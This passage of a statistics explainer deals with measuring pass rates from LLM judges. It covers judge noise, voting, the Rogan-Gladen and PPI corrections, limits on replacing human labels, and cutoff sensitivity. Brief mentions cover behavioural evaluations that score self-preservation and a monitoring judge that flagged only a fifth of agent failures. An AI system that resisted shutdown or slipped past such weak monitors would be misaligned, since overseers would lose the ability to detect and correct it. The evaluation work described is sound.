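| E(π(1 − π)) | 1 call per text | 3 calls | 5 calls | Unlimited calls | Rescoring the same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
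| 0.05 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.14 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Extra calls reduce only the part of the variance that comes from the judge. For the more consistent judge, even unlimited calls would reduce the error by less than one point, because the error from sampling only 60 texts would remain. Extra calls reduce the error more for the noisier judge, but using the same calls to score new texts would reduce it further for either judge.

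Scoring 60 texts five times each does not give 300 independent trials. Treating the verdicts as independent would give a standard error of √(0.21/300), or 2.6 points, which is half the correct 5.3 for the more consistent judge. That judge's 300 verdicts are worth about 74 independent trials, and the noisier judge's are worth about 129.

Rescoring can also mislead because it measures only the judge's variation and leaves out the variation from drawing new texts. If the team repeatedly rescores the same texts with the more consistent judge, the pass rate varies with a standard deviation of only 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues ran their judge five times on one fixed set of outputs for EverydayBench's 77 tasks, and the mean score stayed between 85.5% and 86.3%. This narrow range is good evidence that the judge is stable, but new attempts at the tasks could change the mean by much more.

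### Averaging verdicts, averaging scores and voting

Suppose a text receives the scores 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7. The team can combine them in several ways, which lead to different results:

| Rule | Result for this text | Long-run rate, new method | Long-run rate, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the five verdicts | 0.8 of a pass | 67.1% | 54.2% |
| Majority vote | Pass | 69.2% | 54.7% |
| Average the scores, pass at 6.5 or more | Pass | 69.5% | 54.8% |
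| Average the scores, pass at 7 or more | Fail | 60.1% | 44.7% |

The long-run rates assume the bell curves above and judge noise with an SD of 1. Averaging verdicts estimates the same rate as single calls, but more precisely. This is the right choice if the team wants results comparable with earlier single-call figures. Each text now has a fraction as its result, so the team can't put a simple count of passes into the Wilson formula, but it can compute a standard error from the 60 fractions.

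Taking a majority vote or averaging the scores over several calls reduces the noise, which brings the rate closer to the noise-free 70.3%. The text that averages 7.0 fails on 31% of single calls. With five calls, it fails a majority vote 17% of the time, and its mean score falls below 6.5 about 14% of the time. Averaging does slightly better because voting discards how far each score lies from the cutoff. With either method, a text exactly on the boundary still fails half the time, however many calls the team makes.

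In the last row, the team makes an easy mistake by averaging five scores but keeping the cutoff at 7. A single whole-number score passes whenever the underlying value is at least 6.5, so requiring an average of 7 applies a much stricter standard. The new method's rate drops by seven points, although the texts and the judge haven't changed. A team that scored one method's texts once and the other's five times could create or erase a lead this way.

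Rescoring only the failures is worse because, in the same model, giving each failed text a second chance to pass would raise the new method's rate from 67% to 79%. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) advises researchers to fix the number of calls and the combining rule before they start, and to keep every result. It rules out repeating a call until the answers agree, and deciding to take a majority vote only after seeing the data.

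### How noisy are real judges?

The experiments vary widely, partly because they use different tasks and different measures of consistency.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. It measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

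For yes-or-no verdicts, alpha is approximately the share of the variance that comes from the texts, Var(π) / [p(1 − p)], so it can be used in the formula for the standard error. At a pass rate of 70%, Qwen 3's alpha would imply E(π(1 − π)) of about 0.045 and Llama's about 0.14, close to the values for the two judges in the table of standard errors. The judges were less consistent on MT-Bench, where they chose between two conversations or called a tie. Even Qwen 3 gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61% of examples.

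In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged two responses to each of 29 questions, scoring each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores due to differences between the responses, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With that much noise, a text whose average score is half a point above the boundary would fail on about 20% of calls.

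The standard deviation transfers to other data sets better than the intraclass correlation does. Yagubyan deliberately used responses of similar, high quality, with an average score above 9 out of 10. When responses differ so little in quality, even moderate noise makes up a large share of the total variation in scores. The same judge would have a higher intraclass correlation on texts that ranged from poor to excellent.

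Yagubyan also reports that a majority of 11 votes reproduces the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability on average. That figure comes from a separate experiment in which the judge picked the better of two responses, so it is not a recommendation for scores with a cutoff. Questions with a clear winner needed three votes to reach 95%, while even 50 were not enough for the harder ones.

Gupta and colleagues had several judges score each of 50 Bloom transcripts five times. They added unique text to each prompt so that the system couldn't reuse stored computations. The Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5 varied much more, particularly on reasoning unfaithfulness and self-preservation, and its noise increased with the average score. Bloom's published charts use Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, so judge noise probably has little effect on them, but this may not hold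 for other judges.

How much a judge's scores vary depends on the scoring procedure as well as the model. Huang and colleagues had three versions of their judge each score 50 fixed records of agents' work five times at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word. The version with a single general prompt had an average standard deviation of 4.51 points on a 100-point scale. A rubric written for each task lowered this to 2.64. The full judge, which also received the results of automatic checks and comparisons with cited web pages, had a standard deviation of 1.41.

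Those standard deviations are for scores, not pass rates, but they can be used to estimate how often noise flips a verdict between pass and fail. If the noise follows a bell curve, an output that averages 87% falls below EverydayBench's 85% cutoff on 8% of calls to the full judge and 33% of calls to the single-prompt judge. Better evidence and more specific instructions can therefore prevent many flips without repeated calls.

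In a larger study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese student essays three times each. Repeated calls to the same judge accounted for only 7.8% of the variance in scores. That is a standard deviation of about 43 points on a 1,000-point scale, or 0.43 points on a ten-point scale. With that much noise, a text whose average score is half a point above the cutoff would fall below it on 12% of calls. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found even less noise. Chance-corrected agreement between repeated calls was 0.89 to 0.97, so combining them brought almost no benefit.

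These results don't support a single noise level for LLM judges. A standard deviation of 1 point is on the high side for the ten-point and comparable scales above, but a team has to measure its own judge on its own texts. Texts near the cutoff are the most useful for this because that is where noise changes verdicts.

### Does temperature zero remove the noise?

Lowering the temperature usually removes much of the noise. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 prompt-response pairs five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation was 1.01 points at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. For Sunkavalli's judges, the temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated calls. In Yagubyan's pairwise comparisons, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the share of verdicts that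 disagreed with the majority. The share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

On some tasks, scores vary even at temperature zero. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five runs at temperature zero gave nearly identical marks for structured answers, but only about 10% of essays received the same mark out of 20 in every run. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) tested five commercial models on questions and answers from a company's document search system and found substantial variation at temperature zero. Lower temperatures made scores from GPT-4o and Gemini more stable but had little or no consistent effect on those from two Claude models. Gupta and colleagues, however, found Claude judges very consistent, so a judge's stability on one task is weak evidence of its stability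 on another.

Zhu and Zhang carried out the most closely documented test of repeatability. They wanted to study whether a judge could tell from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They set reliability requirements in advance, and the judge failed them in two successive attempts, so they never began the original study. Their records cover 52,988 attempted requests, but the main results come from much smaller samples.

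In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten candidate solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests byte for byte the next day to a model with the same name. It returned the same ranking for 78 of them, short of the 99 they had required. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of pairs of candidates kept their order. The one-day delay did not explain the disagreement, because later tests found a median agreement of 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between days. Four providers had median agreement between 74% and 88%.

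The likely cause is that providers' servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the calculations. If two options are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one ranks first. Zhu and Zhang tested this on their own server, with software designed to make results independent of the batch. Rankings disagreed in 1.3% of comparisons when the server was otherwise idle and in 10.8% when it handled eight other streams of requests. Load can therefore cause such disagreement, but it may not explain all of it on commercial servers.

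In Zhu and Zhang's first attempt, the judge's estimated probabilities changed by a median of only 0.0067 between repeats, but the median correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.40. Within each group of four solutions, the closest pair typically differed by less than a billionth. In simulations, even 500 samples per estimate never produced rankings stable enough to meet the requirement. Their figures apply to rankings and can't be carried over to scores from 1 to 10, but a cutoff has a similar weakness because it can also turn a small change in a score into a different verdict.

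The standard error would still be 5.9 points if the judge were perfectly repeatable. Every π would be either 0 or 1, so E(π(1 − π)) would be zero and all of the variance would come from the texts. Texts near the cutoff would get the same verdict on every call, but a small change in the judge's instructions might reverse that verdict. Yagubyan compared two judge prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority preference differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases.

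Turning off sampling makes a judge deterministic. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that it also makes the judge's verdicts less accurate, but their evidence is weak. Average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points for the three judges, and no drop was larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

### Why more votes do not remove a judge's errors

A majority vote corrects a wrong verdict only if most of the judge's calls on that text are right. If the judge makes the same error every time it scores a text, a majority vote over five calls will still be wrong.

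Suppose a judge agrees with the reference label on 70% of texts. If each call had an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. But some texts are easy for the judge, and others mislead it on nearly every call. The error correlation, on the same scale as the within-prompt correlation, measures how strongly mistakes on the same text go together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) accounts for this correlation with a beta-binomial model, in which the judge's chance of being right varies from text to text. With an error correlation of 0.7, the model predicts that a majority of five will be right 70.6% of the time, only 0.6 percentage points more than a single call.

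That correlation is realistic. On a benchmark of deliberately difficult comparisons, Yang and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Across all such juries on this benchmark, predictions that assumed independent votes had a median error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the beta-binomial predictions.

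Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps modestly when noise causes more of the judge's mistakes. For Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges, a majority vote over three runs raised average accuracy on SummaC by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

In Sunkavalli's data, the variance from repeated calls was 1,877 squared points, and averaging five calls would reduce it to about 375. Another 3,471 came from disagreement between judges about particular essays, which more calls to the same judge would not reduce. Adding different judges might, but Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also gained less than independent votes would. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, three judges' scores for the same text differed from each other two to four times as much as one judge's scores did over ten runs.

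## What if the judge is wrong in a consistent direction?

If a judge passes too many bad texts or fails too many good ones, its pass rate stays wrong however many texts it scores. Researchers can correct the rate if people have also labelled some texts, because the labels show how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. But with 60 texts and a few dozen labels, the corrected rate is very uncertain, and a team usually learns more by having people grade all 60.

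### How the judge's errors distort the pass rate

Let θ be the reference pass rate, or true rate for short. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly passing texts that it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of truly failing texts that it fails. Raising the judge's cutoff makes it fail more texts of both kinds, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises.

The judge correctly passes a share q1 of the good texts and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones. Together these give

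expected pass rate = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

For a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.8, this is 0.7θ + 0.2:

| True rate | 0% | 5% | 20% | 55% | 66.7% | 70% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pass rate | 20% | 23.5% | 34% | 58.5% | 66.7% | 69% | 86.5% | 90% |

The judge overstates low rates because it has many bad texts to pass by mistake, and understates high rates because it has many good texts to fail by mistake. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a true rate of (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), here 66.7%. A true rate of 70% is near that point, so the judge's figure is close to the true rate even though it gets 13% of the verdicts wrong.

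Differences between methods also shrink. True rates of 70% and 55% appear as 69% and 58.5%, so a lead of 15 points becomes 10.5. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both methods' texts. If the rates differ, the judge can also create a lead or reverse one.

More trials would not help. At a true rate of 5%, they would only bring the judge's figure closer to 23.5%.

Random changes in the judge's verdict between calls also count as errors here, so the team should score the labelled texts in the same way as the others, with the same number of calls and the same rule for combining them.

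### Error rates of real judges

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured both error rates in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

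Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything, which would be right 92.5% of the time.

The expected pass rate for such a judge is 0.21θ + 0.75, where θ is the true share of valid feedback. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the expected pass rate is 94.4%, close to the true rate. If only half is valid, it is still 85.5%. In the invented example, true rates of 70% and 55% would become 89.7% and 86.6%, shrinking a 15-point lead to about three points.

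Voting did little to fix this, since the judges tended to be lenient in the same way. A majority of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid caught 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. But Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four worked best.

Other judges have done much better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of review comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 for random guessing and 2 for perfect judgment. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found sums between 1.14 and 1.46 for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 on a harder task, predicting which of two chatbot answers a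 user preferred.

Judges can also flag too few problems. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring deployed transaction agents found only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. In the safety test discussed earlier, the judge flagged none of 60 texts, which ruled out a flagging rate above about 6%. If that judge catches only one harmful text in five, the true rate of harmful texts could be as high as 30%.

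These error rates differ far too much between tasks for a team to borrow them from someone else's study.

### Why Bloom's correlation of 0.86 does not give the error rates

Bloom's published rank correlation can't be put into the formula because it reflects only the order of the scores, not where they fall relative to the cutoff.

Suppose that the new method's 60 scores in the invented data had come from human raters, so that 42 texts truly pass. Two judges rank the texts almost exactly as the humans do, but one adds a point to every score, up to the maximum of 10, and the other subtracts a point:

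| Judge | Rank correlation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one point | Just below 1 | 100% | 50% | 85% |
| Subtracts one point | 1 | 62% | 100% | 43% |

The first judge wrongly passes the nine texts that humans scored 6, and the second wrongly fails the 16 that they scored 7. Both judges have a higher correlation than Bloom's, yet their pass rates are 42 percentage points apart.

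The choice of transcripts also affects the correlation. Gupta and colleagues selected them from across the whole range of scores, which makes it easier for the judge to rank them correctly. A judge can tell a 2 from a 9 but still be unreliable between 6 and 7.

Gupta and colleagues read the few transcripts that Claude Opus 4.1 rated high and the human rated low, or the reverse, and found no systematic error. The disagreements came from technical or jargon-heavy transcripts and from different interpretations of borderline behaviour. This makes a large consistent bias less likely, but a bias of one point would hardly show up in such a check. They also note that they refined the judge's prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped these two models achieve the highest correlations.

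The highest of their three score bands, 7 to 10, starts at Bloom's cutoff, so the same labels could be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, though 40 transcripts would not determine either very precisely. If a judge correctly passes 18 of 20 good texts, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 70% to 97%. If it correctly fails 16 of 20 bad texts, the interval for its specificity is 58% to 92%.

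### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

θ = (pass rate + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the team in the example collects a calibration set of 20 truly passing and 20 truly failing texts, separate from the 60 trials. The judge passes 18 of the first group and fails 16 of the second, so the estimates are q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.8. The new method passed 42 of 60 trials, so its corrected pass rate is (0.7 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 71.4%. If the same error rates hold for the baseline, its pass rate falls from 55% to 50%.

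The corrected rate has three sources of sampling error, because the team estimated the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity from separate groups of texts. With n trials, m0 failing calibration texts and m1 passing ones, and with p for the observed pass rate, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1]/(q0 + q1 − 1)²

For the new method:

1. The 60 trials contribute 0.7 × 0.3/60 = 0.00350.
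2. The 20 failing texts contribute 0.286² × 0.8 × 0.2/20 = 0.00065.
3. The 20 passing texts contribute 0.714² × 0.9 × 0.1/20 = 0.00230.
4. The sum is 0.00645. Dividing by 0.7² gives 0.0132, and the square root is a standard error of 11.5 points.

The 95% interval is 71.4% ± 22.5 points, or 49% to 94%. Without the correction, the margin was under 12 points. It grew partly because the calibration set adds its own sampling error, and partly because dividing by 0.7 enlarges every error along with the rate. Even with unlimited trials, the margin would be 15 points because the calibration set has only 40 texts.

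In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend an adjustment for small samples. It adds about two passes and two fails to the trials, much as the Wilson interval does. It also adds one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration group, so sensitivity becomes 19/22 and specificity 17/22. After a further small shift of the centre, the interval runs from 48% to 99%. This is slightly wider than the unadjusted interval and extends further upwards, but from either one we can conclude little more than that the true rate is probably above one half.

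The correction can make the estimate worse. If the judge really has these error rates and the true rate is 70%, the raw pass rate is only one point too low on average and has a standard error of six points. The corrected rate has almost no bias but about twice the standard error, so it will usually be further from the truth. At a true rate of 20%, the raw pass rate is 14 points too high on average, and the corrected rate is slightly better overall. The team does not know in advance which case applies.

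In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) used an automatic scorer to check for unsupported claims in 300 answers to each of several kinds of prompt. For two kinds of prompt, Crayton corrected the scorer's rate using 48 separately checked answers each, then compared the corrected rate with a reference rater's verdicts on all 300.

| Prompt | Scorer | Corrected, with 95% interval | Reference rater |
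|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to reconsider | 39.7% | 37.2% (26.1% to 44.9%) | 40.0% |
| Confident insistence | 51.0% | 40.3% (24.0% to 52.3%) | 47.0% |

Both corrections moved the rate away from the reference figure. The reference rater was another language model, so the comparison doesn't measure error against human judgment, but it still shows that 48 labels are of little use for correcting the rate.

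### What happens when the judge is barely better than chance

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth. As J approaches 0, the correction divides by an ever smaller number and magnifies every sampling error. The table shows the correction of 42 passes out of 60 for four judges, each with 20 passing and 20 failing calibration texts:

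| Good texts passed | Bad texts failed | J | Corrected rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.90 | 72% | ±15 points |
| 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.70 | 71% | ±22 points |
| 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.30 | 67% | ±60 points |
| 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.15 | 67% | ±124 points |

In the last two rows, the interval covers nearly all of the range from 0% to 100%, or all of it and more. The corrected rate of 67% looks reasonable but is almost uninformative.

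J can be this low in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler had Mistral Large judge a smaller model's answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. J was 0.09, its interval included zero, and the interval for the corrected accuracy spanned most of the scale.

The correction can also fail when there are too few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined how often language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue of films, specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Software often reports negative rates as 0%, which can make a failed correction look like a finding.

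### How many labels does the correction need?

Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They varied the true rate from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points and ran each setting 10,000 times, with 1,000 trials and 200 calibration texts. Ordinary intervals around the judge's pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate.

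They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini predicted the votes for six models, and 10% of the data served as the calibration set. The correction removed most of the bias. Its intervals covered the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they were still 18 to 27 points wide on average.

The number of labels needed depends strongly on the rate. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, given unlimited trials. In that example the judge passes 30% of texts, which corrects to a true rate of 0%, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and a pass rate of 70%, their formula gives about 550 labels.

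A better split between passing and failing texts can reduce how many need labelling. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set, for example ten texts of each kind, and using the estimated error rates to divide the rest. The ratio of failing to passing texts should be about (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)). In their example, this means 15 failing and 25 passing texts instead of 20 of each, which lowers the margin only from 22.5 to 22.1 points.

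### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's pass rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the method's texts. The team subtracts the human pass rate on that sample from the judge's, then subtracts this difference from the judge's pass rate on the other texts.

Suppose people label 40 more texts drawn at random from the new method and pass 30. The judge passes 29 of the 40, including 27 of the 30 that people passed. The judge's pass rate is therefore 2.5 points too low on this sample, so PPI adds 2.5 points to the original 70%, giving 72.5%. The 95% margin of error is 16 points, compared with 22 for the Rogan-Gladen correction on the same data.

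However, the 40 human labels alone would give 75% with a margin of only 13 points. Plain PPI relies fully on the judge's verdicts and so takes on their noise as well. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and lets the judge adjust it only partly:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 60 texts − judge's rate on the 40 texts)

The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the human labels closely and when there are many unlabelled texts. In the example λ is 0.39, so the estimate is 75% + 0.39 × (70% − 72.5%) = 74.0%, with a margin of 11 points. If the judge is useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, so PPI++ degrades much less than Rogan-Gladen when J is small.

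Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, plain PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and that no standard method is more precise than a well-tuned PPI++ for pass-or-fail labels. In their tests on Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 labels per comparison, 90% intervals were on average 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++. But by the textbook formula, the labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. With judges this weak and so few labels, the judges' verdicts seem to have added no precision.

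PPI makes the stronger assumption that the labelled texts are a random sample of the output whose pass rate the team wants to know. The team's earlier calibration set, with 20 good and 20 bad texts, is not such a sample, so plain PPI would give a wrong estimate. The judge passed 22 of those 40 texts, two more than it should have, so PPI would subtract five points and report 65%. Rogan-Gladen gives 71.4% and can still use this set, because it needs only the judge's error rates within each group, not a realistic mix of the two.

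Lee and colleagues consider this an important advantage because teams often collect labels in advance and reuse them while the quality of the outputs changes. They simulated a true rate of 50% with calibration sets that had pass rates from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. For their judge, plain PPI would be off by up to 10 points.

But the simulation kept sensitivity and specificity fixed, and a real judge's may vary. Judges make more errors on texts near the cutoff, so a calibration set of obviously good and obviously bad texts makes both error rates look too small. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can also affect a judge, and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long responses. Each group would then need its own labels. If a team can label its own method's output, a random sample with PPI++ is the better choice. Rogan-Gladen is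 more useful if the only available labels come from a set with a different mix of good and bad texts.

### How many human labels can a judge replace?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how precise any such method can be. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, with passes counted as 1 and fails as 0. However many texts the judge scores, an unbiased estimate can be no more precise than one based on human labels alone, with 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels.

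They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the labels is no higher than the evaluated model's pass rate. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels required. For example, suppose a model passes on 90% of tasks and the judge is right about 85% of them. Over 100 tasks, the judge gives 15 wrong verdicts, which is more than the ten true failures it is supposed to find.

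This is common when a new model is better than its judge. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, which tests chatbots, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the saving was often far below a factor of two.

In the example, the judge agrees with 35 of the 40 random labels, or 87.5%. This is above the human pass rate of 75%, so the condition for the limit isn't met, but ρ² is only 0.46. Unlimited judge verdicts would make the 40 labels as informative as about 74 labels, and the 60 verdicts the team has make them as informative as about 55.

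Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about judges, but their results are compatible with this limit. If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and the true rate is 50%, applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to a very large number of verdicts gives the same precision as using over four times as many labels without the judge. At a true rate of 96%, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the corrected estimate is less precise whatever the true rate.

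Dorner and colleagues note some ways around the limit. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, and researchers may be able to train a specialised judge. They also found that a judge that agrees with 85% of the labels can still produce a rate up to 15 points too high or too low if all its errors go in the same direction.

With only 60 trials, these methods have little data to use. If people grade all 60 texts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and the team needs no assumptions about the judge. A judge is worth using when it is accurate and can score thousands of texts that nobody has time to read.

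### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that accounts for the judge's errors. The judge now flags failures, so its sensitivity is the share of true failures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses it flags.

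Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge flags 90% of true failures and 5% of acceptable responses. The judge would then flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of the responses from a model exactly at the limit. The developer has the judge score 10,000 responses and certifies the model if the flagged share is far enough below 13.5%. The developer chooses the safety margin so that a model at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing.

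If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model would pass with a flagged share below 12.9%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 9.3%. If the developer estimates those error rates from 20 failing and 180 acceptable calibration responses, the flagged share must be below 10.8%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 6.8%. A model with a true failure rate of 8% would usually pass the first test and fail the second. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap", and only more labels or reliable prior knowledge of the judge can narrow it.

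They also derived a condition for when the judge is more useful than the human labels alone. The judge in the example meets it when the limit is 25% and the true failure rate is 15%. It doesn't when the limit is 10% and the true rate is 5%, because false alarms are then about as common as real failures. To meet the condition there, the judge's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 2%. When failures are rare, a judge therefore has to be very unlikely to mark an acceptable response as a failure.

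In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses, the test rarely certified models that exceeded the limit. It outperformed human labels alone only when the judge was capable. PPI-based tests usually had more power, especially with poor judges, but no practical method matched the version of the test that uses known error rates. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because their test shows what is wrong with a judge. They warn that its approximations become unreliable when there are very few calibration examples or failures are very rare.

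### When the human raters disagree

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the labels contain mistakes, even a perfect judge will appear to make errors, and the effect can be large when few texts truly pass.

Suppose 10% of texts truly pass and a human rater mislabels 10% of all texts at random. Among 1,000 texts, the rater correctly passes 90 and wrongly passes another 90. A perfect judge would pass only half of the texts the rater passed, so its measured sensitivity would be 50%. Two such raters would agree on 82% of texts, close to the 81% agreement between the two people who checked responses for Min and colleagues, in a sample where few responses passed.

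Errors that the judge and the raters share make the judge's measured error rates too low, so the correction leaves the shared bias in place. This can happen when confident but wrong explanations mislead both. Showing raters the judge's verdict can also lead them to repeat its errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the verdict, and the sample was too small to rule out that this influenced the labels.

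The team can reduce random labeling mistakes by having several people label each text independently and using the majority label. A single rater may be a poor standard. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in earlier research on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than individual raters did.

For a question like whether an explanation is clear to lay readers, some disagreement may reflect real differences between readers. The team could then define the true rate as the share of explanations that most readers find clear, or as the chance that a randomly chosen reader finds a randomly chosen explanation clear. If 60% of readers find each explanation clear, the first rate is 100% and the second is 60%.

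## How much does the result depend on the rating scale and the cutoff?

The team's lead of 15 percentage points depends on its cutoff of 7. With a cutoff of 8, the same scores would have given a lead of 7 percentage points, and with a cutoff of 9, the baseline would have been ahead.

### Moving the cutoff through the invented data

| Cutoff | New method passes | Baseline passes | Lead in texts |
|---|---|---|---|
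| 5 | 57 (95%) | 54 (90%) | 3 |
| 6 | 51 (85%) | 46 (77%) | 5 |
| 7 | 42 (70%) | 33 (55%) | 9 |
| 8 | 26 (43%) | 22 (37%) | 4 |
| 9 | 8 (13%) | 9 (15%) | −1 |
| 10 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

Raising the cutoff by one step fails every text that scored exactly the old cutoff. Going from 7 to 8 fails 16 more of the new method's texts and 11 more of the baseline's, so the new method's lead shrinks by five. Moving the cutoff by any amount changes the lead by the difference between the numbers of texts from each method that switch between passing and failing.

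The reversal at 9 comes from a single text, so it provides almost no evidence about the long-run rates. But a reversal can last if one method's scores vary more, because that method can have a lower average and still produce a larger share of excellent texts, along with more poor ones. Here the baseline's scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the new method.

The mean scores are 7.08 for the new method and 6.72 for the baseline. A text with a score of 7 passes the cutoffs from 1 to 7 and fails the other three, so its score equals the number of cutoffs it passes. The mean score is therefore the sum of the pass rates at all ten cutoffs. The difference in means is the sum of the leads at those cutoffs, counted in texts, divided by 60. The leads add up to 22, including the two-text lead at a cutoff of 4, and the step from 6 to 7 supplies nine of them. The mean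 weights every step of the scale equally, while a pass rate counts only one step.

With whole-number scores, "above 7" means "at least 8", so the new method would score 43% under one definition of Bloom's elicitation rate and 70% under the other.

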